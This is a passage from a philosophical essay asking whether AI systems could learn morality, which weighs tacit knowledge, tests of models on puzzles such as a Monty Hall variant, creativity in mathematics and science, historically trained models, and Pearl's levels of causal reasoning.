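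He borrows a story from the writer Theodore Roszak to show what such a world leaves out. A skilled psychiatrist listens carefully to patients who have nightmares, think of suicide or believe that people are watching them and mean them harm. He does his best, but they all get worse. Then we learn that his office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp and his patients are prisoners there.

The story shows how much understanding can depend on context, but here a single written sentence supplies the missing context. Hardly any of Fjelland's readers have been in a concentration camp, either. He says they can partly understand the prisoners because they too are in the world, presumably meaning that they have known fear and hunger. This narrower claim, that text can supply the facts of a situation but not a sense of what it is like to live through it, is harder to dismiss. But it is not obvious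 how much of that sense anyone needs to judge that the patients should be rescued rather than treated.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) makes a more general argument, based on the difference between small and large worlds. In a small world, every problem is already defined, with a starting point, a goal and a limited set of steps that might connect them. Living things inhabit a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. Jaeger argues that an algorithm can never leave its small world, because that world consists only of its code, its formatted data and the computer it runs on. He thinks a robot's body would not help, because engineers would still have to supply the interfaces to its cameras and arms, whereas a living cell builds its own interfaces with its surroundings.

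Suppose a man asks his wife whether she minds him going out, and she texts back "Fine." The message is well defined as data, but he still has to work out whether she minds. A language model that reads the same message faces the same badly defined problem. The point about interfaces is not much stronger. A deaf woman with a cochlear implant hears through an interface that engineers designed, and sound reaches her nerves as coded electrical pulses, but she can still hear that her sister is upset.

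Jaeger also argues that no algorithm can work out what is relevant. To limit its search to the facts that matter, it would first have to know which facts matter, and so on without end. This is close to Ryle's regress and has a similar answer. Jaeger points out that even a bacterium can tell food from poison. It can do this without searching through a list of facts because evolution has kept the mechanisms that respond to the right chemicals. Training likewise keeps the changes that make a network respond to the right things. Jaeger would reply that food matters to the bacterium, which has to eat to stay alive, while nothing matters to an algorithm. That may be true, but it has more to do with whether a machine would care about anyone than with what it could know.

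Denning's recent version puts more weight on culture. As *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* reports, he argues that the assumptions behind any conversation rest on earlier conversations, which rest on still earlier ones, and that larger networks will never acquire the embodied knowledge we call culture. In his view, a robot might imitate a violinist, but without a biological body it could not grasp how she feels when she plays. Denning also admits that how people hold tacit knowledge is largely a mystery, and that nobody knows what to measure in the body to reveal it. This weakens his case, because if nobody knows what the knowledge consists of, nobody can be sure that none of it appears in what people write. People can also learn a culture's assumptions without tracing them back to their origins, as a child does when she learns that her uncle is only teasing without knowing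 how the family's jokes began.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Denning divides tacit knowledge by subject, into domains such as common sense and performance skills. The sociologist Harry Collins divides it into three kinds, according to what keeps people from writing it down. Text can convey some of these kinds better than others.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, often because nobody has noticed that it matters. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of an early gas laser. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode. This kept the connecting wire short, which was essential, but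 they could copy the habit without knowing that. The explanation became common knowledge only later. People can therefore eventually write down any particular piece of relational knowledge, but new work keeps producing more.

Somatic tacit knowledge, such as a cyclist's sense of balance, comes from having a body and using it. People can't acquire it just by reading a description. A robot would have to practise for itself, and what it learned would suit its own body. Some moral skill is somatic, such as knowing how firmly to hold a frightened patient's hand. Much of it isn't, since someone who is bad at comforting people by touch can still write a very kind letter of condolence.

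Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and changes as the group does, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. A machine could learn to salute as a soldier does, with the same movement every time. But a greeting has to vary with the company and the occasion, and one that pleases old friends may strike a stranger as hostile or mad. Moral judgement seems to need a great deal of this kind of knowledge. There is disagreement about whether text can convey it, and Collins and Thorne think that writing captures only part of it, and only after a delay.

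### The fringe paper and the goat

Their main evidence comes from physics. In a 2014 study, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One respondent called it professionally done, but the group recognised it as fringe science and decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, who had achieved little. The journal's authors seemed mostly to cite one another, and the paper read like a typical cranky attack on relativity. Collins added that the physicists' training had already taught them where to direct their attention. He thinks physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to each other in small, closed groups, and language models don't take part in those conversations.

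Most of these reasons can be at least partly recovered from written sources, though. A model could learn from published records what the author had achieved and who cited whom. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might stumble on similar criteria that way, but they say physicists would not be comfortable relying on such statistics, which would rule out every radical new idea. They report no test in which a model judged the paper, so the study shows how physicists make the decision but not whether a model could make it.

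Collins and Thorne did test models on the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch. She should switch, because her first choice had a one-in-three chance of being right, so the other closed door has a two-in-three chance of hiding the car. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still advised switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. ChatGPT later got this right, which Collins and Thorne think happened because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had corrected the answer by hand.

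They therefore wrote a new version and gave it to twenty language models in late April 2025. In it, the few survivors of an apocalypse agree to play the Monty Hall game. The contestant picks box A, the host opens box C to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. A survivor might well prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car that nobody can refuel. In that case she should stick with box A, which has a two-in-three chance of holding the other goat.

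The panel included GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and a Claude model. All twenty advised switching to win the car, and none considered that the goat might now be worth more. Claude mentioned the "limited resources" of such a world but concluded that the maths was the same. Fourteen people also replied, after the researchers explained the original puzzle and its solution to them. Collins and Thorne discarded two replies that gave no reasons and two that disputed the original solution. The other ten all said that a survivor might prefer the goat.

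The contrast is striking, but less clear than scores of ten out of ten and none out of twenty suggest. The people had just heard the standard solution, so they may have guessed that the apocalypse was mentioned for a reason. The two who gave no reasons may never have thought of the goat. Many of the twenty models were closely related, since they came from only about ten companies, and in "the Monty Hall game" everyone normally wants the car. Collins and Thorne also don't report asking the models which prize a survivor would want, so the models may have known the answer and failed to use it. They call this overshadowing, where a famous problem distracts from the details of the current one. In one example, GPT-4o was asked how likely a dead cat put in a box with a nuclear isotope was to be alive a day later. It answered 50 per cent, though it probably knew that dead cats stay dead.

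Much newer models have since replaced those twenty, so the scores don't describe current AI. A better score from a newer model would not settle the argument, because Collins and Thorne predicted that models would pick up the answer from discussions of their paper within a year or two. A fairer test would use puzzles that nobody had published before the model's training ended. One such result already counts against their theory. Collins tried a version in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Probably nobody had discussed that version online, and Collins and Thorne admit that they don't know how ChatGPT did it.

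A mistake like the one with the goat would be serious in moral life. Suppose a receptionist turns a woman away at five past eight because visiting hours ended at eight, though her father is dying upstairs. He has given the usual answer without noticing that her father's condition makes it wrong in this case.

### What training picks up from people's choices

Collins and Thorne looked for a failure. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, instead measured how much a model can learn about a group's preferences beyond what anyone has put into words. They gathered 317 million judgements that people had already made about 2.8 million texts, such as readers' votes for stories and reviewers' decisions on papers. The texts came from seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The researchers turned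 them into 42 prediction tasks and compared three ways of predicting which texts people would favour:

- **Verifiable.** Computer programs check each text, for example to see whether new code breaks a test that it used to pass.
- **Articulable.** A language model also scores each text on criteria written in words, such as whether small tensions keep readers turning the pages.
- **Full.** The researchers train a fairly small language model directly on the texts and on what people chose, with the criterion scores included.

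They scored each method by how often it ranks a favoured text above one that people passed over, so guessing scores 0.5. If *A* is the score using programs and written criteria, and *F* is the score of the full model, then:

articulable share = (*A* − 0.5) / (*F* − 0.5)

For readers' votes on stories in one Reddit forum, *A* was 0.665 and *F* was 0.792, so the articulable share was 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57 per cent. The remaining 43 per cent is what the full model predicted and the criteria did not. Correcting for accidental clues, such as the time of day a story was posted, lowered the full model's score towards 0.73, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

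Overall, the articulable share was at least 85 per cent in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, creative writing and peer review. The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in each judgement (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks), as we would expect if the missing part were what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. When the two methods disagreed about which paper was most likely to attract citations, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other.

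The study can't show what fraction of people's tacit knowledge the training recovered, because it defines the tacit part as whatever the full model predicted beyond the written criteria. By that definition, training recovered all of it. Anything the model missed is counted in a remainder, together with noise and individual taste. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap between the full model and the written criteria is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and a good editor might have put into words some of what the automatic search missed. The researchers tried longer searches, better wording and stronger judges, and the gap remained.

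Even so, the result is a problem for step 2. A model with no body, which had never belonged to any of these communities, used texts and choices to learn something about their preferences that a very long list of criteria did not contain. These preferences are mostly about quality rather than right and wrong, and a model can predict a group's taste without sharing it. But the sceptic can no longer assume that outsiders can never learn what a group has not put into words.

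### How much body, and how much company

Human cases also suggest that a person can become a moral agent with much less bodily experience than most people have. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, and learned language from words that her teacher spelled into her palm. She went on to campaign for women's votes and workers' rights. But she could feel hunger, pain and touch, and she had a family and a devoted teacher. No human case could show that a moral agent needs no bodily experience, because every human has some.

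Collins himself gives language a larger role than Fjelland or Denning do. He and Robert Evans use the term interactional expertise for the ability to talk about a field as its experts do without being able to practise it. Collins, a sociologist, spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and came to understand their field. A male midwife has never given birth, but after talking to hundreds of women in labour he may know better than many mothers what to say at a bad moment. If conversation can teach this much, an AI's lack of a human body is less of an obstacle than it seemed.

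Interactional expertise comes from talking with people, and books are not enough. Collins and Thorne think a machine might be able to join the conversation. They can imagine placing a model that handles speech in a group of physicists, where it would pick up understanding by listening, as Collins did. They add that it would need a structured upbringing, as a physicist has, and that letting models learn from unlimited speech would be dangerous because nobody could correct so much input afterwards. That is a good reason to be careful about whom a machine learns from, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn from well-chosen people.

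Taking part also has to change the participant. A language model's weights usually stay fixed once its developers release it, so a conversation may leave it with saved notes but no new habits. A system that kept learning in use would be closer to an apprentice. So would a hospital robot that changed how it approached patients after they flinched when it came up behind them. Neither would satisfy Denning, since the robot would still not know what it is like to be a frightened patient. But step 3 of the revised argument describes machines as people have built and used them so far, and engineers could build machines that it describes less well.

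### Norms that a community keeps revising

Sixty years ago many doctors told the family that a patient was dying but didn't tell the patient. Most doctors would now think that wrong. A model trained on the medical writing of that time would have learned the old practice, and would keep recommending it if its weights stayed fixed. Even a recently trained model will be a little out of date if Collins and Thorne are right that new ideas circulate in speech before they reach print. A woman who comes home after ten years abroad is also out of date, but she catches up by living among people again, and nobody concludes that she is incapable of learning morality. Likewise, a model's being out of date is a flaw in what it has learned so far, but little evidence about what it could learn if it were able to keep up.

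Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors disagreed 60 per cent of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Reviewing each other's work made their judgements more consistent, but adding more rules did not. A machine that could change when its judgements were corrected could take part in such a review.

Keeping up with a community is not the same as being moral, because communities can be wrong. One of Collins's physicists said he knew he might be ignoring an unknown Einstein, and moral reformers can be ignored in the same way. Many people who had bodies, childhoods and communities dismissed the early opponents of slavery as cranks. A machine that had learned only the prevailing view would have done the same. To object, it would have to think of a way of living that its community had not yet accepted. Others would also have to take its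 objection seriously, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that a machine could ever have the moral authority for that.

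## Testing for creativity

If Ada Lovelace was right, no machine could think of a way of living that people had not already described to it. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in 1950. If she meant that machines never surprise us, he said, she was wrong, because they often surprised him. This reply is weak, since even a pocket calculator can surprise someone who is bad at arithmetic, and Turing expected critics to credit the surprise to him, not the machine. His better reply was that nobody can be sure their own original work did not come from what they were taught or from following well-known general principles, and if that rules out originality,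 people are not original either.

Training has also made part of Lovelace's claim out of date. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by two parallel paths, which nobody knew how to order it to do. A sceptic can still say that a language model only rearranges its training text. But rearrangements range from trivial changes to work that wins Nobel Prizes, so it helps to have a scale of creativity.

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Margaret Boden counted an idea as creative if it was new, surprising and valuable, and described three ways to reach such an idea. Combination puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when somebody first compared the heart to a pump. Exploration works within a set of rules and finds something nobody had noticed, such as a new chess opening. Transformation changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Geometers did this in the nineteenth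 century when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found other consistent geometries.

Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A girl who works out for herself why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has been creative, even though the proof has been known for more than two thousand years. Learning morality mostly needs this first kind of creativity. People who test machines prefer ideas that are new in history, because a model can't have copied an answer that nobody had found.

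### Deutsch's argument

Boden's scale applies to one idea at a time. David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), treats creativity as a single general ability that a system either has or lacks. His argument about machines and morality goes like this:

1. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations without limit.
2. Some explanations are moral: they say why an act or a way of living is right or wrong.
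3. Therefore a true AGI could create moral explanations, and so could learn morality.
4. A system without this ability is not an AGI, however many tasks it can do.

Deutsch thinks a good explanation is hard to vary. In the Greek myth, winter comes because a goddess mourns while her daughter is in the underworld, but any quarrel among the gods would explain it equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to replace as an explanation of winter, and it also implies that Australia has summer during the European winter.

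Deutsch's opening premise is a definition that demands much more than the ability to do most intellectual tasks. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) builds on Deutsch and defends defining general intelligence without reference to tasks. He points out that prehistoric people had general intelligence, though they couldn't have done any of our jobs. That is fair, but nobody can observe an unlimited ability, and Thomas accepts that no test for it could be definitive. Deutsch's argument, like Boyles's, also doesn't cover any very capable machine that fails to meet the definition.

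Thomas thinks today's language models are not AGIs in this sense. A model's design, vocabulary and maximum input fix a family of functions that it could compute, and training only changes which of them it does compute. He compares it to a calculator, whose functions are also fixed. The comparison seems too quick. An alphabet of 26 letters and a limit of a thousand pages fix a family of possible books that includes *On the Origin of Species*. Such a limit matters only if it excludes the new explanations or the system can't find them. Thomas has a stronger objection, that models usually stop learning once they are in use, though engineers could change that.

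The argument requires little more than the claim that some reasons for a moral view are better than others. People who think moral views only express feelings could reject the second premise, but even they usually accept this claim.

The step to the conclusion is weaker. An ability to create any explanation includes the ability to create wrong ones. A program that printed every possible string of letters would eventually print the best moral theory anyone could write, but it could not identify it. Deutsch would say that creativity includes criticism, which weeds out bad explanations. Experiments do much of the weeding in physics, but it is less clear what does it in ethics. If Deutsch is right, people have always had this unlimited ability, yet they kept slaves for thousands of years. Thomas himself says that a general intelligence need not learn every subject equally efficiently or reliably,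 so an AGI might still get ethics wrong long after it had mastered physics.

So the argument supports a claim about capacity. If engineers can build something that fits its definition, that machine could eventually find any moral explanation that a person can find. The argument doesn't show that the machine would act on the explanation. It also doesn't clearly extend to a nurse's ability to tell when to stop talking, because what she knows may not consist of explanations at all.

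### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to look for new ideas from machines, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But even in mathematics, a test of originality can easily mislead. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of these problems, had marked them "open" because he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. This was a useful literature search, but it wasn't creative in either of Boden's senses.

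The first result that mathematicians treated as historic came on 20 May 2026. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most experts believed his guess that the number of pairs could not grow much faster than the number of points, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. Within weeks people had improved the result and used related techniques on other problems. The result ranks as a high order of combination on Boden's scale.

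*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests how often models can solve open mathematical problems under fixed conditions and without human help, which a single success can't show. From the 652 problems still open on his website, Bloom chose 68 conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Each attempt was limited to $300 of computing and 72 hours, with no internet connection or human guidance.

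A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, Astra raised its total to 5. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. One of the extra solutions disproved a conjecture by Erdős about sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection adds up to a different total. He conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power *n*. Astra also disproved another conjecture in all six of its attempts, using what seem on a first look to be three distinct arguments, which doesn't look like the recall of one memorised proof.

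A score of 3 per cent may understate what Astra can do, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom are also cautious about how original the solutions are. A small change to an old method sometimes solves an open problem, and experts need time to tell whether a proof contains a significant new idea. They also note that the benchmark tests solving problems but not finding them, which many mathematicians consider harder.

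Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI, which on 6 October released 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results and written largely by an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

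Independent checking of the results is far from finished. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that it revised 14 others. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even when a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

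People can also dispute where the ideas in a proof came from, and showing that the proof is correct doesn't settle this. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that the company had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

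Most of these results are exploration, though some involve striking combinations. None is a clear case of transformation, and Epoch's test mostly rules it out. The checker has to reject any submission that alters a definition in the problem or adds an axiom, because otherwise a model could make any conjecture true by changing its meaning. A mathematician can still invent a powerful new concept without changing the axioms, and the 722 manuscripts may contain one. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed several of the problems itself, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed. That would be interesting evidence about its ability to find questions, but OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about it.

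### Ideas for scientists to judge

Outside mathematics, programs can seldom check ideas, so researchers ask experts to judge them. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted the puzzle and background from each preprint, removed its hypotheses, and had 26 language models propose new ones. They then invited each preprint's authors to rate five of the AI hypotheses for their paper on novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true, and how willing they would be to adopt them. Altogether, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

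The simpler models tended to propose much the same ideas. Models trained to reason at length before answering covered a wider range. But every model was less likely than the human authors to propose a null hypothesis (that one thing has no effect on another, or that two groups do not differ). Bao and colleagues suggest this is because journals publish few null findings, so few appear in the models' training data. The scientists rated the AI's ideas in social science as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than its ideas in the other fields.

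These results are too weak to support the verdict "lacks the imagination." The scientists rated only AI ideas, so their ratings do not show that people's ideas were better. The models seldom proposed null hypotheses unprompted, but they might produce plenty if asked. Some of the models that Bao and colleagues name, such as o4-mini, are also considerably older than Astra. On Boden's scale, the models were combining and exploring ideas, though they explored some regions much less than others. They had little chance to show transformation because the researchers had already chosen the puzzle.

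The judges were biased toward ideas that resembled their own. Their willingness to adopt an idea depended more than twice as much on how likely it was to be true as on how novel it was (coefficients of 0.31 and 0.12). Replacing them with language models did not help, since no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35. A panel like this would probably have given low ratings to an idea that changed the rules of its field, much as respectable people dismissed the early abolitionists.

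The results from mathematics and from this study differ partly because ideas are easier to check in mathematics. A model working in Lean can try a thousand bad ideas and discard them, because Lean checks each proof. Proposals about how people should live have no such checker, and ethics is at least as divided as the social sciences, where the models did worst.

### Why a moral agent needs new ideas

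Some situations are new to everyone. When hospitals began using mechanical ventilators, doctors cared for patients whose hearts were beating but whose brains had permanently stopped working. The old rule that a person was dead when breathing and heartbeat had ceased no longer gave a usable answer. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed a new criterion based on the brain, which was an example of transformation because it changed what counted as death.

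More often a moral agent needs an option that nobody has listed. A caller says he is a patient's husband and asks which ward she is in. The rules let the receptionist tell him or refuse, but she offers to take a message upstairs, so that the patient can decide. A test that offered only the two listed answers would leave out the best one. The agent has to think of such an option before choosing it, and Boden notes that this can be a matter of chance, as when someone chooses a present after happening to notice a reminder that a friend likes purple.

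Criticising a norm that everyone accepts takes more creativity, and most people never do it. Many honest and considerate people never questioned their society's terrible practices, but we still think of them as moral agents and even blame them for that failure. An AI therefore doesn't have to be a moral reformer to be a moral agent, though one that talks to millions of people could do a lot of harm by repeating their society's worst mistakes.

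### A model raised on slavery

Suppose engineers trained a model only on the laws, sermons, newspapers, account books and letters of a plantation colony of about 1750, and removed every objection to slavery so that the model couldn't simply repeat one. To reject slavery, the model would have to use all three of Boden's kinds of creativity.

The AI could begin by comparing things that the colonists kept apart. In their essays, they claim that slaves are contented and incapable of managing their own lives. Their newspapers carry notices about runaways, in which an owner describes a skilled carpenter who reads well and may have forged his own pass. Contented people don't usually run away, and a man who can forge a pass can probably manage his own life.

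The model would then need to explore what the colonists' own principles imply. They preached that people should treat others as they would want to be treated, which seems to cover the carpenter. The colonists made exceptions. One was that slaves were heathens, but owners kept slaves who converted, and in 1667 Virginia passed a law saying that baptism did not make a slave free. By Deutsch's standard, this reason never explained much, because the owners could lose it and still defend slavery. The model would have to conclude that no difference between the carpenter and his owner justifies owning him. This is a kind of null claim, which Bao and colleagues found that models seldom make unprompted.

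Finally, the model would have to drop the rule that a person can be property. The colony's laws of debt, inheritance and contract all depended on this rule, so the model would also have to imagine how people could live without it. It would then have to present the result as its own judgement. Training to predict text discourages this, because the best prediction of a planter's letter is a letter in favour of slavery. Writing such a letter would show that the model could predict what planters wrote, but it would be weak evidence about what the model could work out if asked to judge.

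Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but researchers have built models close to what it would need. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one on 54 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. They report that another model, which was supposed to know nothing after 1930, correctly named the American president of 1936. A modern editor's footnote could likewise teach a model that slavery is wrong. Teaching a model to answer questions can also introduce modern opinions if the examples are modern, so Luo and colleagues built their example answers almost entirely from words in the historical passages. This keeps modern opinions out, but it also trains the model to answer as writers of the time did, which is a problem if the aim is to see whether it can disagree with them. Their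 own model would be unsuitable for the test anyway, because text up to 1913 includes the writings of abolitionists.

So far, historical models' answers to moral questions have mostly reflected the views of their period. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth say in *History LLMs* that models trained only on text from before a fixed date reproduce the value judgements of their time more reliably. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", one produced the antisemitic stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The phrase was a leading one, and a single sample from a very small model is weak evidence of what a capable model could work out.

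*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) put twelve contested questions to a historical model, on subjects such as contraception, capital punishment and interracial marriage. The researchers could compare its majority answer with early opinion polls on eight of them, and it matched on five, where coin tosses would match on four on average. The three mismatches don't show independent thought either, because the polls were taken after the model's period and public opinion may have changed in between.

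A better test would look for ideas that came after the training text. Owain Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, proposes training a model on text up to 1989 and seeing whether it can reinvent later ideas such as the web. The programmer Simon Willison reports that the makers of Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, want to know whether such models can invent things from after their cutoff. A moral version of this test would check whether a model reached a later moral view and whether its reasons for that view were missing from its training text. *ProgressGym* (Yang, 2024) provides part of what this would require, with 18 models covering nine centuries of text and a task in which an AI has to anticipate moral change. But a model could predict that slavery will lose support without seeing anything wrong with slavery.

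## Testing for counterfactual judgement

An AI could predict that people will come to condemn a practice and still be unable to judge what any one person did. Judging an action often means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the person had acted differently. The argument from human-level ability therefore relies on counterfactual judgement as well as creativity. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which help to show what a test of counterfactual judgement must measure.

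Observational questions, at the lowest level, are about which things occur together. Suppose hospital records show that patients who get a certain drug die more often than patients who don't, so P(death | drug) is greater than P(death | no drug). This may only be because doctors keep the drug for the sickest patients, so we can't tell from the records whether the drug is dangerous.

Interventional questions are about what follows from an action, such as how many patients would die if doctors picked them at random to get the drug. Pearl writes this as P(death | do(drug)), where "do" means that somebody sets the value rather than observing it. A randomised trial can answer this question because doctors give the drug at random, regardless of the patients' condition.

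Counterfactual questions, at the highest level, concern a case that has already happened. For example, if a man was given a drug and died, we can ask whether he would have lived without it. To answer, we have to keep everything the drug did not affect, such as his age and the state of his heart that night, and change only whether he was given the drug.

AI researchers often use "counterfactual" more loosely. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of AI systems that model their surroundings, places "counterfactual simulation" at the second of its own three levels. A system might meet that description by simulating the effects of actions it could take next. In Pearl's terms, it would be answering interventional questions, and it might still be unable to determine whether the man would have lived.

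### Blame, regret and excuse

Suppose a father misses his daughter's school play and says that his train was cancelled. The train was cancelled, and cancelled trains do make people miss plays. But he was still in the pub when it should have left, so he would have missed the play anyway and his excuse fails. Statistics about trains and plays could not have shown this, because the excuse is about one man on one evening.

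Regret is often about a single case too. A mother who sent her son to school with a cough may think that he would be well if she had kept him at home. If he already had pneumonia that morning, she still has reason to be sad, but less to regret. Blaming someone for a result usually also involves comparing what happened with what would have happened if they had acted differently. When a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, we blame her for his injuries partly because he would have been unhurt if she had stopped.

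Some blame doesn't depend on what would have happened. A nurse who injects a patient without reading the label is careless even if the injection does no harm, and we only need to know how dangerous such injections generally are to see this. "He would have died anyway" isn't always an excuse either. If two people separately put a fatal dose of poison in a man's tea, he would still have died if only one of them had done it, but both are to blame. To explain why, we have to ask what would have happened if neither had done it, which is another counterfactual question.

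Deciding what to do is different because it depends on the likely effects of an action. The hospital receptionist has to know what is likely to happen if she tells a caller which ward his wife is in, which is an interventional question. So an AI that could answer only interventional questions might act well much of the time, but it would have trouble working out afterwards whether it owed anyone an apology.

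### A nurse, a drug and a coin

A small example shows how much interventional and counterfactual questions can differ. Let X = 1 if a nurse gives a patient a drug, and Y = 1 if the patient dies. Let U be an unobservable fact about the patient, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose the nurse gave the drug and the patient died, so X = 1 and Y = 1. The ward might work in either of two ways. In model A, Y = U, so the drug makes no difference. In model B, Y = 1 exactly when X and U differ.

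| | U = 0 | U = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, drug | lives | dies |
| Model A, no drug | lives | dies |
| Model B, drug | dies | lives |
| Model B, no drug | lives | dies |

Half the patients die in every row. A randomised trial with a million patients would therefore give the same result in both models, a death rate of one half with or without the drug.

Pearl's method for answering the counterfactual question has three steps:

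1. Use what happened to work out U.
2. Change X from 1 to 0 and leave U alone.
3. Work out Y again.

In model A, the patient's death means that U was 1, so he would have died without the drug too, and the nurse made no difference. In model B, his death after getting the drug means that U was 0, so he would have lived without it, and the nurse killed him. If a fraction *q* of patients follow model B and the rest follow model A, the probability that he would have lived without the drug is *q*. The trial gives the same death rates for every value of *q*, so it can't determine where between 0 and 1 this probability lies.

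Settling the matter requires some knowledge of the mechanism. In model A, U might be a burst artery that the drug does nothing for. In model B, U might be a gene. Patients who have it need the drug to survive, and the drug poisons patients who lack it. A pathologist who found that the dead man lacked the gene would have good evidence that the drug killed him. If researchers could measure U, they could also run the trial separately on patients with U = 0 and U = 1, so that the drug's good and bad effects in model B would no longer cancel out.

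Less knowledge is sometimes enough. If doctors know that the drug never saves anyone, then equal death rates mean that it never kills anyone either, and the man would have died anyway. Unequal rates also narrow the range of answers. Suppose 50 in 100 patients die with the drug and 10 in 100 die without it. At most 10 of those 50 would have died anyway, so there is at least an 80 per cent chance that a patient who got the drug and died would have lived without it.

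Even a wise coroner who had only the trial's death rates could not say whether this man would have lived, so it would be unfair to conclude that a machine lacks a human ability because it can't say either. A good test checks whether the machine uses a mechanism it knows, and whether it admits ignorance when it doesn't know the mechanism.

### What a capable agent must have learned

A language model may be able to learn about mechanisms from text, because the text it learns from includes reports of drug trials, pathology textbooks and coroners' verdicts, in which people state what causes what. Most of us learned about burst arteries that way too. Sceptics may object that a model learns only from a record of which words go with which, and cite the causal hierarchy theorem. As Richens and Everitt (2024) explain in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, the theorem shows that observational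 data are almost never enough to answer every interventional question. But text that includes causal claims is more than a table of observations.

Richens and Everitt, who work at Google DeepMind, ask what an agent must have learned if it copes well when its surroundings change. They make four main assumptions:

- The world consists of variables, each with a finite number of values, linked by cause and effect. The agent's score depends on its decision and on some of these variables.
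- The decision doesn't change the variables that affect the score. A weather forecast meets this condition, but treating a patient doesn't.
- No single way of deciding is best whatever the world is like.
- The agent copes without further training after any change from a very large set. Each change resets variables by a fixed rule, such as forcing one to a given value, or picks at random among such resets. The agent knows which change has taken place.

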